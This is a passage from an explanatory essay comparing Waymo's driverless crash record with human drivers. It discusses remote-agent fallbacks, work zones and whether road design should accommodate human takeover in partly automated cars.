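The correction in the third step accounts for only part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.91, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

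The match is imperfect because it does not account for the time of day, and because Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt. But crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so an attentive, sober driver would compare better with Waymo than the average driver.

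An independent study by the IIHS found similar results. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. Crashes of the kind that drivers would normally report to police were 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Jacobs adds in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so lower speeds may explain part of the difference in severity.

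### Why the record does not compare fallbacks

Waymo's figures compare a complete driverless service with ordinary driving. The service has different sensors from a human driver, drives at different speeds and cannot be drunk, and all of these affect crashes even when no fallback is needed. The 82% therefore does not show whether remote staff and automatic stops are better than a person who takes over.

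Comparing Waymo with the Level 3 cars would not settle the question either, because those cars drove themselves on motorways, while Waymo's figures exclude freeways, where the company has not driven enough miles. The figures therefore do not cover the closed lanes of 2026. A fair test would run the same software on the same roads, with an occupant who could take over in some cars and remote staff as the fallback in the others. It would have to count delays and blocked ambulances as well as injuries, because a car that blocks an ambulance may never appear in crash statistics.

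Waymo's record shows that a service can operate without an occupant as fallback and still have a low injury rate on city streets. It also provides some evidence about the risk of stopping, because it includes crashes in which someone ran into a stationary Waymo. Front-to-rear collisions fell by 48%, less than most other types, and made up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes up to March 2026. Some may have involved a car that had stopped because its system couldn't handle the situation. But the IIHS study found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers' cars, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). Unexpected stops don't seem to have been a serious problem at city speeds, though they might be at 65 mph.

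### The people who still have to read the road

Once no occupant can take over, a road no longer needs to give a driver time to settle back into driving. But Waymo's cars share nearly every street with human drivers, who need the same sight distances and clear markings as before.

People also have to deal with stopped cars. If a driverless car enters a closed freeway lane at night and stops among the cones, a police officer has to find a safe way to approach it. A recovery worker then has to park nearby, get into the driver's seat, and drive out through a temporary layout without having seen the signs on the way in. A clear exit from the work zone and room beside the lane would help this worker for much the same reasons they would help a Level 3 driver.

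The remote agent may have the least information of all, because she has not followed the trip and first sees the road when the car's question arrives. If the car is beside a gore with worn lines, she must work out from video which side is the lane, perhaps while traffic passes at 65 mph. Like a driver who has been reading, she depends on long-term expectancies, so a standard layout should help her answer quickly and correctly. Researchers could test this by showing agents video of ordinary and unusual junctions and timing their answers.

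Roadworks also have to be recognisable to software. Waymo's summer fix included identifying planned closures better in advance, and the European trials sent this kind of information to cars by radio. Advance information cannot replace the cones, because other drivers and the road crew rely on them and a police officer may close a lane without notice.

### Whether human takeover is a passing stage

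The strongest case against designing roads for takeovers is that takeovers may soon disappear. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company had committed in 2013 to taking the human "completely out of the loop", as Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* reports. If other manufacturers follow, partly automated cars could be in use for only a short time. An interchange lasts for many decades, while the first Level 3 cars were on sale for about four years. A road authority that rebuilt an interchange to suit drivers taking over might finish the work when they no longer needed it.

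This is a good argument against building expensive, permanent structures only for takeovers, such as the long transition lanes in the 1990s plan. Like the objection about cost, it is a much weaker argument against repainting worn lines or choosing a clear layout.

Even if partial automation is a passing stage, it may last a long time. Manufacturers are still launching Level 2 systems, and a car sold this year could easily be in use in the 2040s. Waymo, the leading driverless company in the United States, offered freeway service in only five metropolitan areas before withdrawing it from all of them. Most Level 2 and Level 3 driving takes place on fast roads, where driverless systems are not yet ready to replace the human fallback.
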